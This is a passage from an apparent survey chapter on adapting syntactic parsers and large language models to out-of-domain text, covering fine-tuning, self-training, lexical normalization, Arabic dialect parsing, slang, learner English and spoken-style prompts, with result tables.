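The most direct remedy is to annotate some of the new text. Davidson, Yu and Yu (2019), in *Dependency Parsing for Spoken Dialog Systems*, annotated 1,500 utterances from people talking to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa platform. The text is a speech recogniser's output, with no punctuation and with the recogniser's mistakes left in. They extended the UD guidelines for such text, for example by adding a label for turns that the system had cut off too early, which happened in up to 5% of cases.

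The training set had 1,000 utterances and the test set had 500. One biaffine parser learned from these 1,000 alone. Another learned from the English Web Treebank first and was then *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on the dialogue. All the parsers used fixed word vectors and had no pretrained encoder.

| Training data | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| Tweets | 77.2 | 66.4 |
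| Web text and tweets | 77.4 | 65.8 |
| Dialogue only | 75.7 | 58.3 |
| Web text, then dialogue | 85.1 | 77.8 |

Adding tweets to the web text did not help, but adding 1,000 short utterances raised LAS by 12 points. A parser trained only on those utterances found heads almost as well as one trained on the whole web treebank, but there were too few utterances for it to learn the labels.

Head accuracy rises by 7.6 points, so more than a third of the LAS gain comes from better labels on words that already had the right head. Some of that must come from matching the dialogue annotators' conventions. The web-trained parser usually labelled an opening "so" or "and" as a conjunction or adverb, where the annotators often used a discourse marker label. Other gains look more substantial. The fine-tuned parser marked 31 words in the test set as abandoned by the speaker, while the web-trained one marked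 three. The two annotators agreed on 80.5% of words, and the fine-tuned parser scores within 3 points of that, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

Fine-tuning can damage what the parser knew before. Davidson and colleagues don't report how their parser did on web text afterwards, and in Tran and colleagues' experiment, further training on read news cost a parser 12 points on conversation. In *Extending a Parser to Distant Domains*, Joshi, Peters and Hopkins avoided this by mixing newspaper sentences into every batch of new examples. Their phrase-structure parser, with the ELMo encoder, had these F-measures on questions and on biomedical abstracts:

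| Annotated target sentences | Questions | Biomedical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 94.9 | 86.2 |
| 100 | 95.6 | 86.9 |
| 400 (questions) or 500 (abstracts) | 96.0 | 88.2 |
| 2,000 (questions) or 14,000 (abstracts) | 96.4 | 90.2 |

The first 50 questions added a tenth of a point each, the next 50 added about a seventh as much each, and the last 1,600 added almost nothing. Keeping the newspaper trees also helped, since training on 2,000 questions without them gave a score of 95.3, slightly lower than training on 100 questions with them.

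Training on 50 biomedical sentences raised the parser's recall, the share of gold phrases it found, from 72.5% to 82.3%, but raised precision by less than 2 points. So before the extra training, the parser was mainly leaving phrases out. A newspaper-trained parser does this if it keeps long noun phrases flat where the annotators divided them further, as Dredze and colleagues had found in another biomedical treebank. A few dozen sentences can't supply much vocabulary, but they are enough to teach a rule like that, which may explain why recall rose so much.

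Annotators needn't draw whole trees either. Like Jamshid Lou and colleagues' parser, this one scores each string of words separately, so if an annotator marks only some phrases, training can use those and skip the rest. In "Diameter AC is perpendicular to chord BD at E", the annotator bracketed three phrases, one of them "to chord BD". Here is what that bracket tells the parser:

| String | Training signal |
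|---|---|
| to chord BD | a phrase of some kind |
| perpendicular to chord | not a phrase, because it cuts across the bracket |
| chord BD | none |

Training on 63 geometry sentences marked up like this, with about three brackets in each, raised the share of test sentences without errors from 45% to 73%, and the newspaper score did not drop. Joshi and colleagues then looked at the remaining errors, noticed phrases like "the segment labeled x", and wrote three more training sentences with that pattern. After that, two more of the 62 test sentences had no errors. Because they had chosen the pattern by looking at those same test sentences, the gain illustrates how to use the method but is hardly a measurement of how well it works.

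### Self-training and its blind spots

Self-training is an attempt to replace annotation with raw text, which costs almost nothing. *LLM-enhanced Self-training for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2023) describes the usual loop. Developers train a parser on the existing treebank, run it on raw text from the new genre, add the trees with the highest confidence scores to the training data, and repeat.

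*Effective Self-Training for Parsing* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) describes a parser that learns from its own output with the help of a second program, a *reranker*. The parser proposes 50 trees for each sentence, and the reranker picks one based on details of the whole tree that the parser can't use. The chosen trees are better than the parser's own first choices, so the parser can learn from them. On newspaper text, this raised the F-measure by 1.1 points, to 92.1.

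McClosky and colleagues then applied the method to other genres. For raw text they used more news, up to 2.5 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*, so the parser never trained on text from the genres it was tested on.

| Training data | Brown, parser | Brown, with reranker | Switchboard, parser | Switchboard, with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal* treebank | 82.9 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
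| *Journal* treebank and self-parsed news | 87.1 | 87.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| Brown treebank | 86.7 | 88.4 | not given | not given |

The parser that was also trained on news it had parsed itself did almost as well on Brown as one trained on Brown's own trees. The researchers think the extra sentences filled gaps left by the small treebank. Accuracy on Switchboard improved much less, partly because newspaper trees lack the label for abandoned words and self-parsed text can't introduce it.

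Raw text from the target genre has brought modest gains. *Adapting WSJ-trained parsers to the British National Corpus using in-domain self-training* reports a gain of 1.7 points from a million self-parsed sentences. When McClosky and colleagues added self-parsed Brown text, the parser improved on its own but got slightly worse when combined with the reranker, and they could not explain why. For speech, Davidson and colleagues cite a 2017 attempt to train a parser on automatically parsed transcripts, which brought no consistent improvement. This was one reason they decided to annotate data.

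The invented figures for vocatives in the first section show how errors can reinforce themselves. Out of 1,000 names in newspaper text, 18 were vocatives with a comma and 98 were subjects with one, hence the parser's 16% chance of a vocative. Now let it label 1,000 names from conversation, of which 400 are vocatives. It calls them all subjects, including the 420 names with a comma. After retraining on both sets, the chance is

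18 ÷ (18 + 98 + 420) ≈ 3%

although the true figure in the conversations is 86%.

A confidence threshold prevents this damage but also removes most of the examples the parser needs to learn from. The parser's confidence is lowest on names with a comma, so a strict threshold discards them, including 360 of the 400 vocatives. The parser could already handle most of the remaining text.

One way to address the problem is *co-training*, in which different parsers label text for each other, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Yu compared co-training with confidence-based self-training and found them equally good for out-of-domain parsing.

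Newer versions use a language model. In *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual order by fitting a sentence to a tree. They parse a sentence from the target genre, keep the tree and a quarter of the words, and ask GPT-4 to fill in the rest to match the tree. Even if the tree was wrong for the original sentence, it can be right for the new one if GPT-4 follows it. They then train the parser's encoder to distinguish real phrases from strings that start or end one word too early or late.

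With 10,000 such trees, the average over the five new genres in the table above rose from 87.1 to 88.5. The same training with natural sentences gave 87.8, so GPT-4's rewriting accounts for about half of the gain. The 2023 method, which has ChatGPT write new sentences and the parser analyse them, reached 88.3. All of these parsers used BERT, which had already brought far larger gains in the same genres.

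### Rewriting the text before parsing

*Lexical normalization* converts the parser's input to standard forms, such as "u r" to "you are", without changing the parser. The MultiLexNorm competition (van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) tested normalization systems on social media posts in 12 languages and language mixtures. The winning system marks one word at a time in its sentence, and a byte-level network writes out that word's standard form. Its developers trained it first on Wikipedia text with artificial misspellings and then on annotated posts.

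Most words in a post are already standard, so plain accuracy would flatter a system that changed nothing. The competition's measure was the error reduction rate:

ERR = (accuracy − share of words needing no change) ÷ (100 − share of words needing no change)

If 90% of the words need no change and a system gets 97% right, it has removed 7 of the 10 percentage points of error, so its error reduction rate (ERR) is 70%. A negative rate means the system introduces more errors than it corrects. The winner averaged 67%, and the runner-up 54%.

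The organisers then parsed tweets before and after normalization, using a multilingual pretrained encoder and parsers trained on standard treebanks. The scores are LAS, calculated after matching the rewritten words to the original ones. The last column shows the effect of manual normalization, which is available for only two treebanks.

| Tweets | As written | Rewritten by the winner | Rewritten by people |
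|---|---|---|---|
| English, chosen for non-standard spelling | 53.7 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| English, Blodgett and colleagues' tweets | 59.2 | 62.7 | |
| English, Tweebank v2 | 60.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| German | 72.7 | 73.6 | |
| Italian, general | 66.5 | 68.3 | |
| Italian, ironic | 70.1 | 72.2 | |
| Turkish | 55.0 | 54.7 | |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.2 | |

The gain from normalization depends on how much there is to correct. In the first row, annotators changed 31% of the words, and the winning system achieved about 70% of the improvement that their corrections brought. In Tweebank v2, they changed 1%. Even perfect normalization gained only 0.4 points there, and the winning system lost 0.9, probably by changing words that were already fine. Training on Tweebank v2 itself had added about 20 points on the same kind of text, so spelling explains very little of why those tweets are hard for a parser trained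 on web text.

The task also excludes adding or deleting whole words, so "my sister stuck at the airport" stays without its verb. A replacement can also hide a word's grammatical role. Joshi and colleagues describe a geometry program that replaced formulas with dummy words before parsing. A formula such as "2x = 3y" can be a clause in one sentence and a noun phrase in another, and a single dummy word can't serve as both. Turning emoji back into words worked very well in Aluguvelly's inference test, but rules had substituted those emoji for known words.

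*MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, January 2026) extended MultiLexNorm to Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. It also introduced a system with three steps. A detector flags words that need changing, a list of common replacements from the training data handles the easy ones, and a large language model rewrites the rest. With GPT-4o, the system's average ERR was 53.5%, about the same as the 53.6% of the 2021 winner, which was retrained without artificial misspellings. The GPT-4o system did far better on Thai, at 44% against 7%. On Korean, both systems made more words wrong than they corrected. Buaphet and colleagues leave the effect on parsing to future work, so the 2021 figures remain the better guide for that.

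Normalization models need their own annotated data, and with too little of it they can spoil more words than they repair. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a small model from scratch on the 2021 data. It always did more harm than good on Spanish and Italian, which had only about 550 and 920 corrected words to learn from. For most of the other languages, training on several languages together was a poor substitute for more annotation. Average ERR across the ten languages on which the model worked peaked at 32% with two training languages and fell to 19% with all twelve.

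### Gain per annotated sentence

The next table compares the gains with the annotation they required. F-measure and LAS are different scales, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The last column gives the problem each method mainly addresses, judging by the results above.

| Method and test | Annotated target sentences | Gain in points | Gain per 100 sentences | Main problem addressed |
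|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, biomedical abstracts | 50 | 6.4 (F) | 12.8 | conventions, structures |
| Fine-tuning, questions | 50 | 5.0 (F) | 9.9 | structures |
| Fine-tuning, chatbot dialogue | 1,000 | 12.0 (LAS) | 1.2 | structures, conventions |
| Normalization, three sets of English tweets | 2,360 posts with corrected spelling | 2.5 (LAS) | 0.1 | unseen spellings |
| Self-training on news, Brown | none | 2.6 (F) | | gaps in a small treebank |
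| BERT, Switchboard | none | 8.4 (F) | | unseen words, some structures |

The rates make small experiments look better, because the first few training sentences improve a model the most. Davidson and colleagues tested only one amount of training data, and their first 50 utterances may have helped as much as Joshi and colleagues' first 50 questions. Correcting the spelling of a post is also much quicker than drawing its parse tree.

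The gains from new data and pretraining don't simply add up, either. Joshi and colleagues' parser needed so few examples partly because it had a pretrained encoder. Davidson and colleagues' parser had no such encoder, so a modern parser would probably start from a higher score on their dialogue and gain less. Consistent with this, in more recent work, training on child-parent speech added about 5 points of LAS to Stanza, and training on learner speech added about 6 to a parser with RoBERTa, though both used far more than 1,000 annotated sentences.

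## Large language models: what broad training data changes

A large language model learns to predict text from a large part of the public web, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. To parse a sentence with one, a user writes a *prompt* that describes the task and includes the sentence, and the model writes out the tree as text. The training data usually includes many forum posts, blogs and transcripts, so it is no longer clear which kinds of text are out-of-domain for these models.

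### What is out-of-domain for a web-trained model

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a large language model's training mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to say which kinds of text the mixture covers. For a parser trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, anyone can list the training articles.

The main source for most models is Common Crawl, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as a collection of over 300 billion web pages. Blogspot and WordPress are among its most frequent sites. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Developers usually also filter out duplicates and unwanted material, such as forums full of hate speech. Some collections also contain speech, such as *Common Corpus* (2025), which includes transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos. Private messages should be much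 rarer, because people don't normally publish them.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this uncertainty with a toy experiment. It uses a model trained from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and adds errors to the test stories. These errors are certain to be new to the model, which nobody could say of a model trained on the web.

Training on web pages, like training on other raw text, helps a model handle unfamiliar inputs (covariate shift) but seldom teaches it a treebank's annotation rules (concept shift). *From Approximation to Emergence* counts the prompt format and the scoring rule as part of the test distribution, and adds that a few examples can be enough to specify a labelling convention. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that accuracy can still drop abruptly on inputs as different as another language or highly specialised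 jargon.

### Six varieties of Arabic

A treebank from October 2026 makes it possible to compare these two kinds of shift. In *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026) annotated the same 1,000 sentences in the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis, and added an existing version in Standard Arabic, the formal variety that nobody speaks as a first language. The sentences are translations of travel phrases such as "Which bus goes to the city center?", written in a standardised spelling. They show how the dialects differ, but they are not transcripts of speech and contain no hesitations.

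Grammar differs between the varieties of Arabic. In Standard Arabic, the verb comes before the subject much more often than after it, while in all five dialects the subject more often comes first. Sentences without a verb occur 63 to 91 times in each dialect and 26 times in Standard Arabic.

Abo Mokh and colleagues gave four language models a description of the relation labels and asked them to give the head and label of each word. A second version of the prompt added the trees of the ten training sentences whose wording was most similar to the test sentence. The supervised parser is a biaffine parser with an Arabic encoder, trained on this treebank and four others. The scores are LAS over all six varieties.

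| System | Development set, no examples | Development set, ten examples | Test set, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 72.0 | 87.3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 67.0 | 85.1 | 83.9 |
| Fanar-2 (27 billion parameters) | 15.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout (109 billion parameters) | 24.6 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

The supervised parser scored 88.9 on the development set and 87.5 on the test set, where it beat Gemini by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.0). That lead depends on training with the four additional treebanks. A parser trained only on the 4,200 sentences from which Gemini's examples came scored 85.1, which is within the margin of error of Gemini's score.

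The next table separates Standard Arabic from the dialects, again on the development set.

| System | Standard Arabic | Dialects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser trained on the 700 Standard Arabic sentences | 83.2 | 67.4 | 15.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, no examples | 75.3 | 71.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, no examples | 70.9 | 66.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, ten examples | 86.1 | 87.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, ten examples | 84.3 | 85.2 | −0.9 |

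With matching training data, the dialects are about as easy to parse as Standard Arabic. Parsers trained on 700 sentences of one dialect scored between 81.1 and 85.4 on that dialect, about the same as the first parser scored on Standard Arabic. Nearly all of the first parser's 15.8-point loss on the dialects therefore comes from having the wrong training data. Gemini and GPT, given no examples, lose only 4 to 5 points between Standard Arabic and the dialects.

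But they also make many mistakes on Standard Arabic, and dialect can't be causing those. The last two rows don't measure shift, because the examples could come from the same dialect as the test sentence.

### What ten examples teach

An earlier study of Standard and Classical Arabic helps show what the models lack without examples. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) used the same type of prompt on a treebank with 13 genres and reported both unlabeled and labeled attachment scores (UAS and LAS). CamelParser2.1 is a supervised parser.

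| System | UAS, no examples | LAS, no examples | UAS, ten examples | LAS, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.1 | 72.8 | 88.6 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.8 | 26.9 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 43.0 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| CamelParser2.1 | 91.7 | 89.3 | | |

GPT-5.2 found 84% of the heads without any examples. Ten examples raised its UAS by 4.5 points and its LAS by 12.2, so more than 60% of the LAS gain came from better labels on words that already had the right head. Without examples, the model seems to have identified most of the sentence structure but not followed the treebank's labelling conventions, even though the prompt included the annotation guidelines. Qwen3 and Llama gave most words the wrong head, which is a more basic error. This may be partly because the output format requires the model to give each head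 as a word number.

Adel and colleagues also varied the choice of examples for Qwen3. Its LAS on the development set was 28.9 without examples.

| Trees in the prompt | One tree | Ten trees |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the test sentence | 29.7 | 34.2 |
| Random | 46.3 | 62.2 |
| Most similar to the test sentence | 61.5 | 74.0 |

One similar tree helped about as much as ten random ones. The least similar trees did not work nearly as well as similar ones, which suggests that the examples did more than show Qwen3 how to lay out its answer. Random trees gave about three quarters of the largest gain, probably because they contain common constructions. A similar tree is more likely to contain the exact construction that the model has to analyse.

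"Ten examples" therefore understates how much annotation this method needs. Someone must first annotate a large collection to choose the examples from, and the best parsing set-up used 67% of the available training sentences over a whole test set. The method is also slow. In Abo Mokh and colleagues' experiment, the Gemini and GPT runs together took 71 minutes and cost $66, while the supervised parser processed the same sentences in about 13 seconds on one graphics processor.

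Conventions can also make a language model look better than a supervised parser. Given ten examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.2, compared with 87.5 for CamelParser2.0. But CamelParser2.0 had to give every input exactly one root, and 545 of the 1,918 test inputs have several. When Adel and colleagues removed this restriction without retraining the parser, its score rose to 89.3, higher than Gemini's.

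Both studies supplied the correct tokens for the scores above. This matters in Arabic, where prepositions and pronouns are often written as part of the neighbouring word. When the systems had to split the raw text themselves, CamelParser2.1 scored 86.0, Gemini 3 Flash 85.3 and GPT-5.2 84.1. In a sample of 500 sentences, 56% of Gemini's tokenization errors were tokens that did not come from the input, including English words such as "index" and "village". CamelParser's tokenizer mostly made harmless changes to punctuation.

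### English web text, one step at a time

Even a fairly small language model can beat a conventional parser after further training on dependency trees. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, fine-tuned several models on the English Web Treebank and tested them on other sentences from the same treebank. The models received the correct words and wrote a table with one row per word.

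In the three-step version, a model first writes a table of the words with their part-of-speech tags, then repeats the table with the heads added, and finally repeats it with the relation labels added. For the last word of "I want the red one", the rows would be "5 one NOUN", "5 one NOUN 2" and "5 one NOUN 2 obj", where 2 is the position of the head, "want".

| System | Steps | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
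| UDPipe 2.0 | | 93.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | tag, head and label together | 93.3 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | tags, then heads and labels | 94.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | tags, then heads, then labels | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | tags, then heads, then labels | 95.5 | 94.1 |

Most of the gain comes from writing the tags first. In the one-step version, the model has to choose a head for "I" before it has tagged "want" as a verb. With separate steps, the model has written all the tags before it chooses the first head.

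Matsuda and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training. The models tagged words well almost from the start but learned heads and labels gradually. This is further evidence that web training teaches a model a lot about words and much less about a particular set of rules for drawing trees. The gradual learning also makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the test trees. To check this further, the researchers trained versions of the models that included the test sentences in their training data. LAS rose by 2.3 to 5.2 points, which would hardly have happened if the models had already memorised those trees.

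These scores are in-domain, so they don't measure how well the fine-tuned models would parse conversation. GPT-4.1's much lower LAS on SpokeBench came from prompting without fine-tuning, and the two results can't be compared directly.

In one experiment, Matsuda and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on treebanks of 17 languages and tested it on languages not among them. LAS was 82.1 for Swedish, whose close relative Norwegian was in the training data, but 55.2 for Hindi and 53.5 for Turkish. For Indonesian, UAS was 82.4 but LAS was only 66.6, which means that about 16% of words had the right head but the wrong label.

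### Standard spellings and regional slang

Large language models have much less trouble with the unusual spellings that caused many of the older parsers' errors on tweets. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) asked 12 models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-5, for the standard spelling of words such as "l8", "wknd" and "certianly". Most models got every word right. Only Gemma 2 2B scored below 90%, and some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as reading "wld" as "wild" instead of "would". The test covered only about 35 spellings, all of common words. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini lost less than a point on Aluguvelly's slang version of the inference test.

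Even when a model recognises a word, the spelling can affect how it judges the writer. Nguyen and Rosseel also had the models and 217 people from the UK rate pairs of tweets that differed in one spelling. On a scale from 0 to 100, swapping two letters lowered people's rating of how careful the writer was by 50 points on average, and GPT-5's by 72. Using numbers as letters, as in "2morrow", lowered people's rating by 34 points and GPT-5's by 62. A model that assesses job applications or essays might therefore judge informal spelling more harshly than people do, although Nguyen and Rosseel did not test this.

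Regional slang is harder, at least for small models. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, collected 377 Australian and Indian English expressions, such as "smoko" (a work break) and "prepone" (to move to an earlier time). They removed the expression from a sentence and asked seven models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to fill the gap. The models produced the exact expression 2% of the time on average. Four of them could also be told that the answer was Australian or Indian slang, and with that hint they got 4% right. They averaged 49% when choosing from four options, where guessing would get 25%.

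The next table gives the percentages of correct answers for these four models on sentences that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written around the expressions.

| Model | Australian, free answer with hint | Indian, free answer with hint | Australian, four options | Indian, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 35.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 58.9 | 80.0 |
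| OLMo 2 7B | 4.9 | 6.9 | 39.4 | 40.8 |

The free answers make the models look worse than they are. One item reads "i'd rather ride on the ____ as opposed to taking the stairs", and many words would fit the gap. Dilsiz and colleagues counted "pie" as wrong where the missing expression was "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie. Of OLMo's 120 worst answers, they classed 35 as standard or non-regional words similar in meaning to the expected answer and 38 as incoherent or unrelated. They didn't give the test to people, so we don't know how many gaps an Australian would fill with the expected word.

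The multiple-choice scores are better evidence of the models' knowledge. Qwen3 4B clearly recognises many of the Indian expressions, but OLMo 2 7B does much worse despite being larger. These results don't show how well even larger models would do.

### Learner English in prompts

When a learner asks a language model for help, the quality of the answer matters, and there is no gold tree to compare it with. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied this in *Lost in Translation* with FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 English versions of real requests for help with writing. Qwen3-32B translated each request from Chinese several times, with instructions to imitate different levels of English on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mostly grammar) and mechanics (mostly spelling and punctuation).

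One prompt begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level, while at the highest level the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

Zhou and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 prompts and gave it to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They included Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Another model scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on the five dimensions, and Qwen3.8-27B rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted the equation

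Q = α + β₁C + β₂V + β₃L + β₄M + β₅ log₁₀(S) + other terms

where Q is the quality of the answer, C, V, L and M are the prompt's scores for content, vocabulary, language use and mechanics, and S is the size of the model. The other terms allow for the length of the prompt and answer and for the model's family. Organisation is missing because its scores were too closely related to the others to estimate a separate effect.

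The models rarely copied misspellings or grammatical errors into their answers. But each one-point drop in a prompt's score on one of the four dimensions was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points worse. For a prompt one point lower on all four, the equation predicts a loss of 0.26 to 0.46 points. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

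Content and mechanics had the largest effects, but low content is not really a language error, because the instructions for the lowest level asked for vague or insufficient ideas. A model can't respond to a detail that the prompt leaves out, but the judge saw a good translation of the original request and could mark the answer down for missing that detail. People rated 100 translations at an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, which suggests that this happened sometimes but not usually. The effect of mechanics is more clearly due to the English itself.

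Answers also tended to match the prompt's level of content, organisation and vocabulary, though this finding comes from only three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For language use and mechanics, higher levels in the prompt tended to go with lower levels in the answer, so the models were not simply imitating the user's English.

Qwen3-32B produced the imitation learner English in FABLE, and Chinese was the only source language. Real learners may make different mistakes from the model's, and the learner treebanks show that mistakes vary with first language. The judge is another source of error. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of two people on 100 answers, and it was one of the 34 models it rated. Zhou and colleagues also looked only at the first answer, though a user could get a better one by asking again.

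### Questions in a spoken style

People increasingly dictate their questions. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, August 2026) compared simulated spoken and typed input, without recordings, on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval) and multiple-choice science questions (MMLU-Pro). Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the written questions as someone might say them, and rules added fillers or typing errors. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

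| Version of the question | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | −5.7 | −6.2 | −1.6 |
| Conversational, fillers removed | −6.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 |
| Written, fillers added | −3.4 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Written, no capitals or punctuation | −2.2 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Spoken, then shortened by a model | −26.3 | −14.4 | −1.3 |
| Neighbouring keys hit by mistake | −4.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

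Adding fillers to a written question lowers accuracy, but removing them from a conversational question doesn't restore it. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy depended mostly on how many of the original question's tokens remained, with a correlation of 0.79 across the different kinds of alteration. Adding tokens did little harm if the original ones stayed in place. This could explain why a conversational rewrite lowers accuracy more than a few fillers do, but a rewrite that replaces many tokens is also more likely to change what the question means. Shortening did change some questions. When the researchers kept only questions that a model judged to be unchanged in meaning, the relative loss in accuracy from shortening, averaged over six tests, fell from 24% to 15%. The loss for the conversational version barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

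Extra reasoning before the answer restored almost all the accuracy lost to typing errors but did not help with the spoken versions. Four of the five models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The experiment did not include frontier models, so the results may not hold for them.

In tests, fillers also do limited harm to models that process speech directly. In *VocalBench-DF*, speech models kept about 90% of their normal score on average when the speaker used fillers or paused. About half of the disfluencies that affect wording or delivery lowered that average to below 76%.

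Simulated speech may not contain the disfluencies its designers intended. *Prompts versus Rules* (October 2026) quotes two instructions given to the language model that plays the caller in τ-Voice, a test for voice agents: to use "um", "uh" and "you know", and to avoid filler words. If the simulated caller speaks fluently, a voice agent can pass the test without handling many hesitations.
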